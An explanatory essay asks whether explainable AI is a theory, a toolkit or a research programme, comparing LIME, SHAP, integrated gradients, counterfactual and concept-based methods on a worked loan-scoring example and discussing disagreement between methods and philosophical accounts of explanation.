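# Is explainable AI a unified theory, a set of tools or a research programme?

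## What is explainable AI, and what would make it a theory, a set of tools or a research programme?

Explainable AI, or XAI, aims to make the behaviour and outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model gets its rule for turning inputs into outputs by fitting data rather than from a programmer, and in a large model that rule consists of so many numbers that nobody can read it as a reason for an output. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, trace the concern, which is older than the name, to the 1990s, or to the 1970s if one counts expert systems, which are programs built on hand-written rules. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, date the formal research field to a 2016 programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

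Lending is a standard case. Suppose that a bank scores loan applications with such a model and refuses one applicant, who asks why. That "why" covers several questions:

- *How does the model work?* The answer describes the model in general: which facts about applicants raise or lower the score, and by how much.
- *Why did it give this output?* The answer concerns one application. A common form is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution: so much for income, so much for an old missed payment.
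- *What would have changed the output?* A counterfactual explanation answers this one, for instance that the bank would have granted the loan had the applicant's debts been 2,000 euros lower.
- *Was the decision justified?* No description of the model settles this. An account may show exactly that the score fell because of the applicant's postcode, and leave open whether postcodes have anything to do with repayment, or whether a bank ought to use them.

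It is easy to mistake an answer to the earlier questions for an answer to the last one. Afroogh and colleagues stress that explanations in XAI generally concern how a model works, not how the world works. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from drug discovery, where researchers use importance scores to pick out the regions of a genomic sequence behind some effect. The scores suggest hypotheses, but it takes an experiment to show whether the connection exists in nature.

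Different people ask these questions. The developer wants to find faults in the model. The loan officer, who uses it, has to decide whether to accept a particular score. The applicant, who is affected by the score and usually never sees the model, wants a reason and a remedy. A regulator checks whether the bank obeys the law, which in some places includes rights to an explanation. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used XAI methods. Of the respondents, 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data, the same share wanted to increase trust, 52.9% wanted to debug a model, and only 8.8% mentioned compliance with regulations.

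Afroogh and colleagues conclude that researchers are pursuing incompatible goals under the name "explainable AI". "Incompatible" may be too strong, since a bank could give its developers one explanation and its applicants another. But a method that helps a developer find a bug may not help an applicant, so a claim that a method works is incomplete unless it specifies for whom and for which question.

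### Terms

A *black box* is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose workings the observer cannot follow. Sokol and Flach, drawing on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, distinguish two causes of this opacity. The owner may keep secret a model that its makers fully understand, or the model may be too complex for anyone to understand. Disclosing the model helps only in the first case. Sokol and Flach add that opacity comes in degrees and depends on what the observer already knows, so the same model can be fairly clear to a bank's statistician but opaque to a loan applicant.

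An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow its decision rule directly. A short decision tree, for example, might refuse a loan if debts exceed half of income and otherwise check for missed payments. A tree with thousands of branches can be inspected but is too large for anyone to understand. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate procedure, run after training, that leaves the model unchanged. Madsen and colleagues describe a simple method that takes the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input. If a tiny change in an input shifts the output a lot, that input counts as important. They also report that lenders and insurers mostly use post-hoc methods, because these firms seldom have the expertise to build custom interpretable models and can get a competitive ready-made black box.

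An explanation is *local* if it accounts for one output and *global* if it accounts for the model's behaviour in general. The refused applicant usually wants a local one.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. *Plausibility* is the degree to which it seems convincing to a person. An explanation can be plausible but entirely unfaithful. If the applicant's score was low because of their postcode, but the explanation attributes it to low income, the applicant will probably believe it and may waste a year trying to earn more. Madsen and colleagues call such explanations "false but convincing" and consider them dangerous because they create unfounded confidence in a model.

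Afroogh and colleagues make a more radical argument about faithfulness. If a post-hoc explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model in readable form, and the model would no longer be a black box. So any explanation of a real black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument has force against an explanation that claims to stand in for the whole model, but much less against a local one. The statement that 2,000 euros less debt would have reversed this refusal can be exactly true, and the bank can check it by running the model again, even though the rest of the model remains opaque.

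### A theory or a toolkit

For XAI to rest on a unified theory, researchers would have to agree on what counts as an explanation and what makes one good. They would also need general results that establish when each method works. For example, a result might show that, for a certain kind of model, one attribution method finds the inputs that led to a refusal and another does not.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests what such results might look like. It aims to establish which tasks are identifiable from which families of queries. Roughly, a query is something a researcher can do to a model, such as running it on altered inputs or switching off one of its parts, and a task is identifiable when the answers fit only one explanation. When several explanations fit equally well, the researcher needs a different kind of query or a stronger assumption, because a better algorithm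 will not help. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) proposes a different foundation, in which every explanation is an attempt to recover causes and is judged against a causal model of reality.

Counting how many papers state a definition gives partial evidence of whether researchers share one. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 XAI papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found a formal definition of any explainability objective in only 11% of them. The figure is approximate because a language model read the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small sample of checks. Authors in a settled field also often rely on definitions without stating them, so the low figure would need support from evidence that researchers mean different things.

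A set of tools does not need a theory. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) note in *Zoom In* that the microscope languished for around fifty years before Robert Hooke published his drawings, which included the first picture of a cell, and that the discovery of cells was a purely qualitative result. Tools do need documentation that explains what each one is for, how it is known to fail, and when to use something else.

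*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sensibly argues that the evaluation of a method should match the claim made for it. If its makers claim that it helps loan officers catch wrongful refusals, they should test it on that job, or at least with people doing a closely related task. If they claim only to have improved on a formal measure of interpretability, a calculation is enough. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people about the methods they use. Of these, 70.6% had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 techniques for it. Asked why they had picked a method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% popularity and 29.4% rigorous research behind it. The sample is small, and the variety of techniques may reflect real differences between tasks. Still, if the toolkit came with adequate guidance, rigorous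 research ought to rank higher among the reasons.

### Lakatos's research programmes

"Research programme" here has the meaning given to it by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who wanted a way to tell good science from bad. Karl Popper had proposed that scientists should say in advance which observation would refute their theory. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos objected that scientists do not abandon a theory merely because facts contradict it, and he thought they were often right to keep it.

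He therefore judged a whole series of theories at a time. The theories in a series share a *hard core* of assumptions that their scientists refuse to give up. They also have a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses, which the scientists change as they go. In Newton's physics, the core consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict where a planet will appear tonight, an astronomer has to combine these laws with the masses, positions and speeds of the bodies involved. If the prediction fails, logic shows only that at least one of the laws or other assumptions is false. Newtonians kept the laws, questioned the auxiliary hypotheses and looked for, say, an unseen planet pulling on the one they were watching.

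Scientists could protect any theory in this way, however bad, so Lakatos needed a further condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) divides in two. First, each new theory in the series must predict novel facts, meaning facts that no one would expect from its predecessors, its rivals or common knowledge. Second, some of those predictions must come true. A programme is *progressive* if it meets both conditions and *degenerating* if its theories make no novel predictions or only false ones.

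Newton's programme is the standard example of a successful one. Edmond Halley observed a short stretch of a comet's path and used Newton's laws to calculate that the comet would return in seventy-two years, by Lakatos's count. It returned after both Newton and Halley had died. The popular view at the time was that comets were warnings from God, and Kepler had a theory that they travelled in straight lines, so nobody outside the programme had reason to expect a return. The programme also had a well-known anomaly. Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's laws allow only if another sizable body is acting on it, and there seems to be no such body. Astronomers still kept Newton's theory for decades, until Einstein proposed his, and Lakatos approved of their keeping it. The programme would have been degenerating if they had spent those decades only making excuses for its failures, without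 any new successful predictions like Halley's.

XAI would qualify as a research programme if its researchers shared core assumptions, revised the auxiliary hypotheses around them when a method failed, and made novel predictions that came true. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Lakatos gave Newton no credit for the fact that a dropped stone falls, and by that standard an attribution method that reports that income matters in a credit model has made no novel prediction. *Zoom In* gives an example that would count, in which researchers first find a feature in an artificial vision network and biologists, told where to look, then find it in brains. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) applies the same test to a neighbouring field, the use of neural networks as models of the brain, and describes the repeated confirmation of very similar ideas as a symptom of degeneration.

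Lakatos's test has weaknesses. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) points out that he specified no time scale and that the state of a programme becomes really clear only in hindsight. Lakatos also said that young programmes may need decades. According to *String Theory and General Methodology* (2009), his rules can justify either quitting a programme or staying with it, which may make them better advice for historians than for scientists. Any verdict on explainable AI, which took formal shape in 2016, is therefore provisional. The test may also fit explainable AI poorly, since engineers could build excellent instruments without ever predicting a novel fact.

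*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) offers a quicker check for single methods, grading them on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. Researchers can apply those standards now, but grading one method does little to show whether a series of methods is making progress.

### Before the first paradigm

XAI may also be too immature for any of these labels. Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher and historian of science whose account Lakatos was partly answering, held that a mature science works under a *paradigm*, an achievement so widely accepted that it supplies the community with model problems and solutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes an earlier period of competing schools, each with its own procedures, theories and even metaphysics, which spend much of their energy arguing about fundamentals. The period ends when one school solves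 the shared problems so impressively that the others' followers join it. Kuhn's example, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), is the study of light before Newton, when several schools held variants of Epicurean, Aristotelian or Platonic views and none was generally accepted.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues thought this description fit their own field, mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal components and how they produce its outputs. They found no consensus on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. A 2024 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of publications on the internals of language models, still described interpretability as pre-paradigmatic.

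Madsen and colleagues instead use Kuhn to argue that explainable AI already has two paradigms. One camp believes that people can explain only models designed to be explained, and the other believes that people can explain black boxes too. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) likewise finds that the assumptions behind XAI methods differ as significantly as paradigms do. But the definition that Madsen and colleagues quote from Kuhn requires "universally recognized" achievements, and they report few successes on either side. Without such an achievement, the two camps look more like the competing schools that Kuhn describes before a field has its first paradigm.

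The choice between Kuhn and Lakatos matters in practice. Lakatos believed that we can rationally compare rival programmes by their records of prediction, and Kuhn denied it. If Lakatos was right, evidence could eventually settle the dispute between researchers who build interpretable models and those who explain black boxes.

Most of these descriptions can be true at once. Optics today has both a theory and good instruments. A field with no theory can still have tools that work, and a progressive programme can have tools too crude for a bank to use. A field in Kuhn's early stage cannot have a unified theory, since it would then have a consensus, but it can have a method that answers one applicant's question correctly. Different parts of XAI can also fit different descriptions. Attribution methods could fail a test that the study of network internals passes, or the other way round.

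## How do the main methods explain a decision, and why do they disagree?

A made-up credit model is enough to compare the main methods, because anyone can check the answers by hand. It uses three facts about an applicant: steady income (*I*), a clean repayment history (*H*) and low debt (*D*). Each is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. The bank calculates

score = 40 + 24*I* + 36*HD*

and approves applicants who score at least 70. Because the formula multiplies *H* by *D*, the 36 points go only to applicants who have both a clean history and low debt. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

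There are eight kinds of applicant. Those with both a clean history and low debt score 76, or 100 if they also have steady income. Anyone else with steady income scores 64, and the rest score 40. Suppose an applicant has none of these three features, scores 40 and wants to know why the bank refused. A reference applicant has all three features and scores 100, which leaves a gap of 60 points to explain.

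### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. It works in four steps:

1. Describe the case in terms that a person can follow, such as which words a text contains or which patches make up an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing some of those words or patches at random, and run the model on each copy.
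3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original.
4. Fit a linear model, which has one coefficient per word or patch, to the outputs. Close copies count for more in the fit, and only a few coefficients may differ from zero. Those coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, if *f* is the black box and *x* the case, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

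Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*), where π(*z*) = exp(−distance(*x*, *z*)² / σ²).

The sum runs over the altered copies *z*, Ω penalises complexity, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The procedure uses only the black box's outputs, so it works on any model. With 5,000 copies, explaining a model of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016, and explaining a large image network took about ten minutes.

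LIME can find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier would not have worked on posts from other sources.

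The loan model has only eight cases, so nobody needs to sample. A linear fit over all eight, equally weighted, gives income a coefficient of 24 and gives history and debt 18 each. A fit over only the refused applicant and the three neighbours who differ in one respect gives 24, 0 and 0. Both are correct, because a clean history on its own adds nothing near this applicant but adds 36 points half the time across all eight cases.

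Between these extremes, the coefficients depend on σ. If each change to the applicant's file halves the weight of the altered copy, the fit gives 24, 12 and 12. So the coefficient for repayment history can be anything from 0 to 18, and nothing in the loan model determines which neighbourhood is right. In the survey of practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26.5% of respondents named unclear parameter choices as a problem when they used XAI methods.

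The equally weighted fit also describes the model poorly, missing the true score by 9 points in all eight cases. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may be unfaithful if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest estimating the error of the fit and showing it to the user, and I think a bank should do at least that.

Larger models add randomness, because LIME has to work from a sample of the possible cases and a second run will draw a different sample. Twenty yes-or-no inputs already allow more than a million cases. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to sampling noise, because copies far from the original input have little weight. However, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not overlook.

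### SHAP and the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, a base value plus one number for each input. They then looked for numbers that satisfy three conditions:

- *Local accuracy.* The base value and the numbers add up exactly to the model's output for this case.
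- *Missingness.* An input that is absent from the case gets zero.
- *Consistency.* If the model changes so that an input contributes more, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, then that input's number does not fall.

Only one set of numbers satisfies all three. It is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For input *i* among *M* inputs it is

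φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are present. The Shapley value is the average change in the output when *i* is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. The fraction with the factorials is the share of those orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

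For the loan model, the calculation starts from the refused applicant and adds the three conditions in each of the six possible orders. Income adds 24 points every time. A clean history adds 36 if low debt is already there, which happens in three of the six orders, and nothing otherwise, so it averages 18. Low debt averages 18 for the same reason. The three averages add up to the 60-point gap.

The theorem guarantees a unique answer only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be absent. Most models cannot run with an input such as income left blank, so SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee built on the theorem, fills the gap with an average over other data. The calculation above used a single reference applicant instead. Suppose that the bank compares the refused applicant with the average of all eight kinds of applicant, which are equally common and have an average score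 of 61. The shortfall is then 21 points, and the Shapley values assign 12 of them to income and 4.5 each to history and debt. Income's share rises from 40% to 57%, although the model and the applicant are the same.

Exact calculation also becomes slow, because each added input doubles the number of sets. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose shortcut is Kernel SHAP. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear model to a sample of altered cases, but it takes the weights from a formula that makes the coefficients come out as Shapley values. The weights are infinite for the case with every input present and the case with none, so the fitted model has to match the original model's output in both. For the loan model, it gives exactly 40 with no inputs present and exactly 100 with all of them.

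The coefficients 24, 18 and 18 match those of the equally weighted LIME fit, but only because the model's single interaction involves two inputs. If the 36 points required all three conditions, each condition's Shapley share of them would be 12, while the equally weighted fit would give each condition 9.

Another common shortcut is to treat the inputs as independent of one another. The method may then run the model on people who could not exist, such as a twenty-year-old with fifteen years in the same job, and use the resulting scores to help explain a decision about a real person.

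### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient methods take less computation, but they work only on differentiable models, such as neural networks. The plain gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to each input. If we let the three inputs of the loan model take values between 0 and 1, the gradient is 24, 0 and 0 for the refused applicant and 24, 36 and 36 for the reference applicant.

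One simple variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the case. Another, *gradient times input*, multiplies each derivative by the input's value, so the result depends on how the inputs are coded. The refused applicant gets three zeros because the bank happened to code "no steady income" as 0.

A plain gradient can miss an input that plainly matters. Suppose that the bank caps its scores at 100 and that an applicant's income takes them far past the cap. A slightly different income would leave the score at 100, so the gradient for income is zero, even though the applicant would score much less with no income at all. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed *integrated gradients* to avoid this. The user picks a baseline *x*′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual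 input *x*. The attribution for input *i* is

(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × the average of ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ along the line.

Two requirements motivate the method. *Sensitivity* means that if the case and the baseline differ in only one input but give different outputs, that input gets a non-zero attribution. *Implementation invariance* means that two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. The attributions also add up to the difference between the outputs for the case and the baseline, provided that the model is differentiable everywhere, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In practice, a computer replaces the average with a sum over points on the line. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) says that 20 to 300 points bring this sum within 5% of the average, and calls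 the choice of baseline an open research question.

The derivative for repayment history rises steadily from 0 at the refused applicant to 36 at the reference applicant, so its average is 18. Integrated gradients therefore give 24, 18 and 18, the same as the Shapley values.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree. Replacing *D* with *D*² in the formula leaves every real applicant's score unchanged, since 0² is 0 and 1² is 1, so the Shapley values stay the same. But integrated gradients now give 12 to history and 24 to debt, because the two formulas differ at the values of *D* between 0 and 1 that the line passes through, which no real applicant has.

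Each of the two methods is said to be the only one that satisfies some list of reasonable requirements, or axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients. It then gives four new sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. A uniqueness proof shows that anyone who accepts the axioms must accept the method, but it doesn't help a bank decide which axioms suit its applicants.

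Sundararajan and colleagues also admit that their method does not address interactions between inputs. The same is true of any list that gives one number per input. A reader could not tell from "24, 18, 18" that a clean history has no effect without low debt.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, explain a decision by describing a change that would have altered it, rather than by dividing up the score. For example, they would tell an applicant that the bank refused the loan because their income was £30,000 and would have offered it if their income had been £45,000. This assumes that everything else about the applicant stays the same.

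Many such statements are true of any refusal, since a person who earned ten million pounds would also have got the loan. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, which makes finding it an optimisation problem. For the loan model:

among all *x*′ with *f*(*x*′) ≥ 70, find the one that minimises distance(*x*, *x*′).

Distance here is the number of conditions that change. No single change raises the score to 70. Of the three possible pairs, changing income and history gives 64, income and debt gives 64, and history and debt gives 76. So the counterfactual explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had had a clean repayment history and low debt. It leaves out steady income, the input with the largest Shapley value. An applicant who took the Shapley values as advice and found a steady job would score 64 and be refused again.

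The threshold explains much of the difference. If the bank approved everyone above 60, steady income alone would become the smallest change sufficient for approval. The Shapley values would stay the same, because they divide up the score, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

At that lower threshold there would be two ways to get the loan, since history and debt together would still be enough. Somebody whose trade offers no steady work would much rather hear about history and debt. Wachter and colleagues anticipate this by leaving the measure of distance open, and they say that several varied counterfactuals may help more than the single closest one, partly because some facts about a person are easier to change than others. A realistic change may also involve several variables at once, as when a higher income comes with a new career.

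Counterfactuals of this kind describe only the model. Wachter and colleagues compare them to the case of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. It is true that they would trust that person less if that person had been born in another month, and this explains their belief, but it doesn't make the belief sensible.

### Concept-based methods

The methods described so far explain an output in terms of the model's inputs, or pieces of them, which are sometimes the wrong units. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of patches can explain that label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

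Concept-based methods explain a decision using units that mean something to a person. Commonly, a researcher collects examples with and without a concept, such as a hundred sepia photographs and a hundred others, and records the numbers each produces inside the network. A simple classifier then finds the direction, in the space of those numbers, that best separates the two groups. The researcher shifts the network's internal state along that direction and measures how much the output changes. A newer approach, the *sparse autoencoder*, doesn't start with a list of concepts. It is a second network that re-expresses the first network's internal numbers using a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. People then try to label each unit by looking at what activates it.

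Concept-based explanation, which includes sparse autoencoders, is now the most active part of the field. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 31% of the 617 conference papers they examined were about it, compared with 18% on feature attribution and heat maps of images.

A good concept can remove much of the disagreement between methods. Suppose somebody inspects the loan model and defines a *sound borrower* as one with both a clean history and low debt. The score is now 40, plus 24 for steady income and 36 for being a sound borrower, with no interaction left. Shapley values, single changes and single removals all give 24 and 36, and the smallest change that wins approval is to become a sound borrower. The ranking also reverses, with steady income now the less important of the two. Finding such a concept is harder in a real network, whose formula, unlike the loan model's, is not known. A researcher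 who labels a direction "sound borrower" still has to show that the network uses it that way, rather than responding to something merely correlated with it.

### Several correct answers to one refusal

With the original three inputs, the answers come out as follows.

| Question about the loan model | Steady income | Clean history | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much would each condition add, alone, to the refused applicant's score? | 24 | 0 | 0 |
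| How much would the reference applicant lose without each condition? | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| How much does each condition add on average, over every order of adding them? | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| What is the smallest change that wins approval? | no change | change | change |

The narrow LIME fit and the plain gradient at the refused applicant reproduce the first row. The Shapley values are the third row by definition, and integrated gradients and the wide LIME fit happen to match them here.

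All three rows are correct. The numbers in the first row add up to only 24 because no single change adds the 36 points. Those in the second add up to 96, more than the whole gap, because losing either a clean history or low debt removes all 36 points, so the row counts them twice. The third row gets the sum right by splitting the 36 points equally, which is a fair convention, but no actual applicant could gain or lose just half of them. When two methods disagree, one may be wrong about the model, or both may be right about different things, and the user can't tell which from the numbers alone.

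### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how common such conflicts are. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists from three American companies in technology and finance. Of these, 22 said that they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a loan refusal where one explanation counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against the refusal. Nearly all thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, and looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign.

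Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Four apply to the *k* most important features in each of two explanations:

- *feature agreement*, the share of those features that the explanations have in common;
- *rank agreement*, the share that they have in common and at the same rank;
- *sign agreement*, the share that they have in common and with the same sign;
- *signed rank agreement*, the share that match in both rank and sign.

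The other two measures apply to any chosen set of features. *Rank correlation* runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

They compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They used two tables of data, one with seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants and the other with twenty facts about each of 1,000 German loan applicants. COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring algorithm, had rated the defendants as likely or unlikely to reoffend. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two models built from decision trees on these tables, though the gradient methods could not run on the tree models. They also used a neural network that sorts news items by topic and another that recognises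 objects in photographs.

The methods disagreed on all of them, to differing degrees. For the neural network trained on the defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for at least some defendants. On news items, rank agreement over the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1, so two methods seldom put the same word in the same place. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both worked with patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked with single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, about the same as two random orders.

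Some of these figures can mislead. Feature agreement was among the higher scores for the defendants, but two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, so it could not have fallen below 0.6. Rank agreement understates how similar explanations are, because it treats a word that one method ranks third and another fourth as a complete mismatch. Krishna and colleagues tried less strict versions of their measures and found slightly less disagreement. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, because they kept adding samples until the explanations settled, or used far more than earlier work recommended.

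Much of the disagreement looks like the kind in the loan example. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. This is to be expected, because the plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to an input, while the other two multiply that sensitivity by the input's size or by its distance from a baseline. If a model gives two points for each year in a job, the gradient is 2 for everyone, while gradient times input is 0 for a newcomer and 40 for someone with twenty years' service.

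Two methods can give the same feature opposite signs and both be right. In the loan model, the gradient for income is +24 because steady income would raise the refused applicant's score. The Shapley value of the applicant's income, measured against the reference applicant, is −24 because the lack of steady income has lowered the score. This would count as a conflict under sign agreement. The study therefore shows how often methods differ, not how often any of them is wrong. Krishna and colleagues left the causes of disagreement to later work, some of which treats all the methods as linear approximations over different neighbourhoods.

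### How practitioners choose

Users who know why two methods differ can pick the one that fits their question. Krishna and colleagues tested whether users do this, with 25 participants, about half from universities and half from companies. Twelve of them had also given interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the neural network trained on the defendants' data. The researchers had chosen pairs that disagreed strongly, and in 68% of responses participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

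Participants who were asked which explanation they would rely on chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's general credentials, such as its theory or how new it was. Another 23% reflected a belief that LIME and SHAP are the right methods for tabular data. These are reasons to trust a method in general and have little to do with what the user wants to know about the defendant.

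A further 32% of the reasons were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better, which worries me more. Choosing this way favours plausible explanations, so it will fail exactly when the model is doing something strange. One participant noticed that gradient times input had given weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. Someone who prefers whichever explanation looks sensible would have discarded that warning.

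The study's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements by ad hoc rules or do not know how to resolve them. It is based on the 14 people who said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear method, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. With so few respondents, the percentage could easily be quite different elsewhere, though it fits with the larger survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which ease of use and popularity counted for more than rigorous research. Measuring faithfulness would not settle every case either. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are many such measures and that users have no clear way to choose among them.

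Krishna and colleagues recommend first deciding what the explanation is for, then choosing the method that best serves that purpose. In the loan example, this works well for an applicant who wants a remedy, since only the last row of the table gives one. It works less well for someone who wants to know how much income mattered, because someone still has to choose a baseline.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead changes the model, adding agreement between explanation methods to the goals of training so that developers can decide how much disagreement to accept. But a model whose explanations agree may make different decisions from the original. If the bank replaced its formula with 40 + 24*I* + 18*H* + 18*D*, all the attributions in the table would become 24, 18 and 18. An applicant with steady income, a clean history and high debts, whom the old formula refused with a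 score of 64, would now score 82 and get the loan.

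## Do researchers agree on what an explanation is?

Researchers do not agree on what an explanation is, and the disagreement is much older than explainable AI. Philosophers of science have argued about explanation since at least 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published a formal account of it. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez counts at least a dozen analyses of the concept. Of these, the accounts that matter most for XAI centre on causes, conversation and understanding, and a method would have to meet different requirements under each.

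### Causes, answers and understanding

The philosopher James Woodward holds that explaining an outcome means naming some factors and correctly describing how the outcome would change if somebody set them to other values. The refused applicant in the loan model has no steady income, no clean repayment history and high debts. "You were refused because of your history and your debts" counts as an explanation on Woodward's account, since changing both would raise the score from 40 to 76, above the threshold of 70. "You were refused because of your history" does not, because a clean history alone would leave the score at 40. A method satisfies this account if its what-if statements are true, whether or not anyone finds them helpful.

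Intervening on a model is far easier than intervening on the world. A bank can run the same application twice with one input changed, but a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. This ease can obscure whether an explanation is about the model or the world. For example, researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as low risk. Doctors had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention kept more of them alive. "Asthma lowered this patient's risk score" was therefore true of the model, but a hospital that took it to mean that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous, and sent asthmatics home, could have killed people.

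The same ambiguity appears in a technical dispute about feature attribution. Some researchers shuffle the values of one input at a time and measure how much worse the predictions get. Critics object that if the data include both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces records of pregnant men, and the model may fail on them only because its training data contained none. They would instead measure what an input adds once the other inputs are known. Both sides can be right, because shuffling suits an auditor who wants to know what the model relies on, while the critics' measure suits a scientist who wants to learn about patients.

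Tim Miller's 2019 review of the social sciences treats explanation as part of a conversation. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect a few selected causes instead of all of them. The choice of contrast can change the answer. If the refused applicant asks why the bank approved a neighbour who scored 76, the answer is history and debt. If they ask why a cousin scored 64, the answer is income. The Shapley values don't explain either difference. People in a conversation can also ask follow-up questions, whereas LIME and SHAP each produce a single, fixed explanation. After an unexpected diagnosis, a doctor may want to ask about cells and a patient about diet.

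Páez doubts that anyone will find a formal definition of explanation for AI. He would rather call the field "understandable AI" and judge its methods by what their audience can do afterwards, such as predict the system's outputs, repair it or game it. This makes understanding measurable. He cites a 2021 experiment in which van der Waa and colleagues tested whether participants could identify the factor behind a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. Rules helped with the first task but not the second, and counterfactuals helped with neither, so a statement can be true in Woodward's sense without helping its audience understand the system.

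Páez therefore prefers *surrogate models*, simplified versions of the whole system, such as short decision trees, that show how the inputs work together. He accepts that these are never entirely accurate and asks only that they be "true enough", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

### Rationalisation or idealisation?

Critics of post-hoc methods think this concedes too much. LIME's linear model computes a different function from the neural network it explains, and sometimes gives different outputs. On this view, its explanations are rationalizations that give users a false sense of understanding. Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, says that such explanations "must be wrong" because a perfect one would be the model itself, the same reason Afroogh and colleagues gave. Schuster and Boge (2025) hold that a trustworthy explanation must at least reflect the relevant processes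 behind a prediction.

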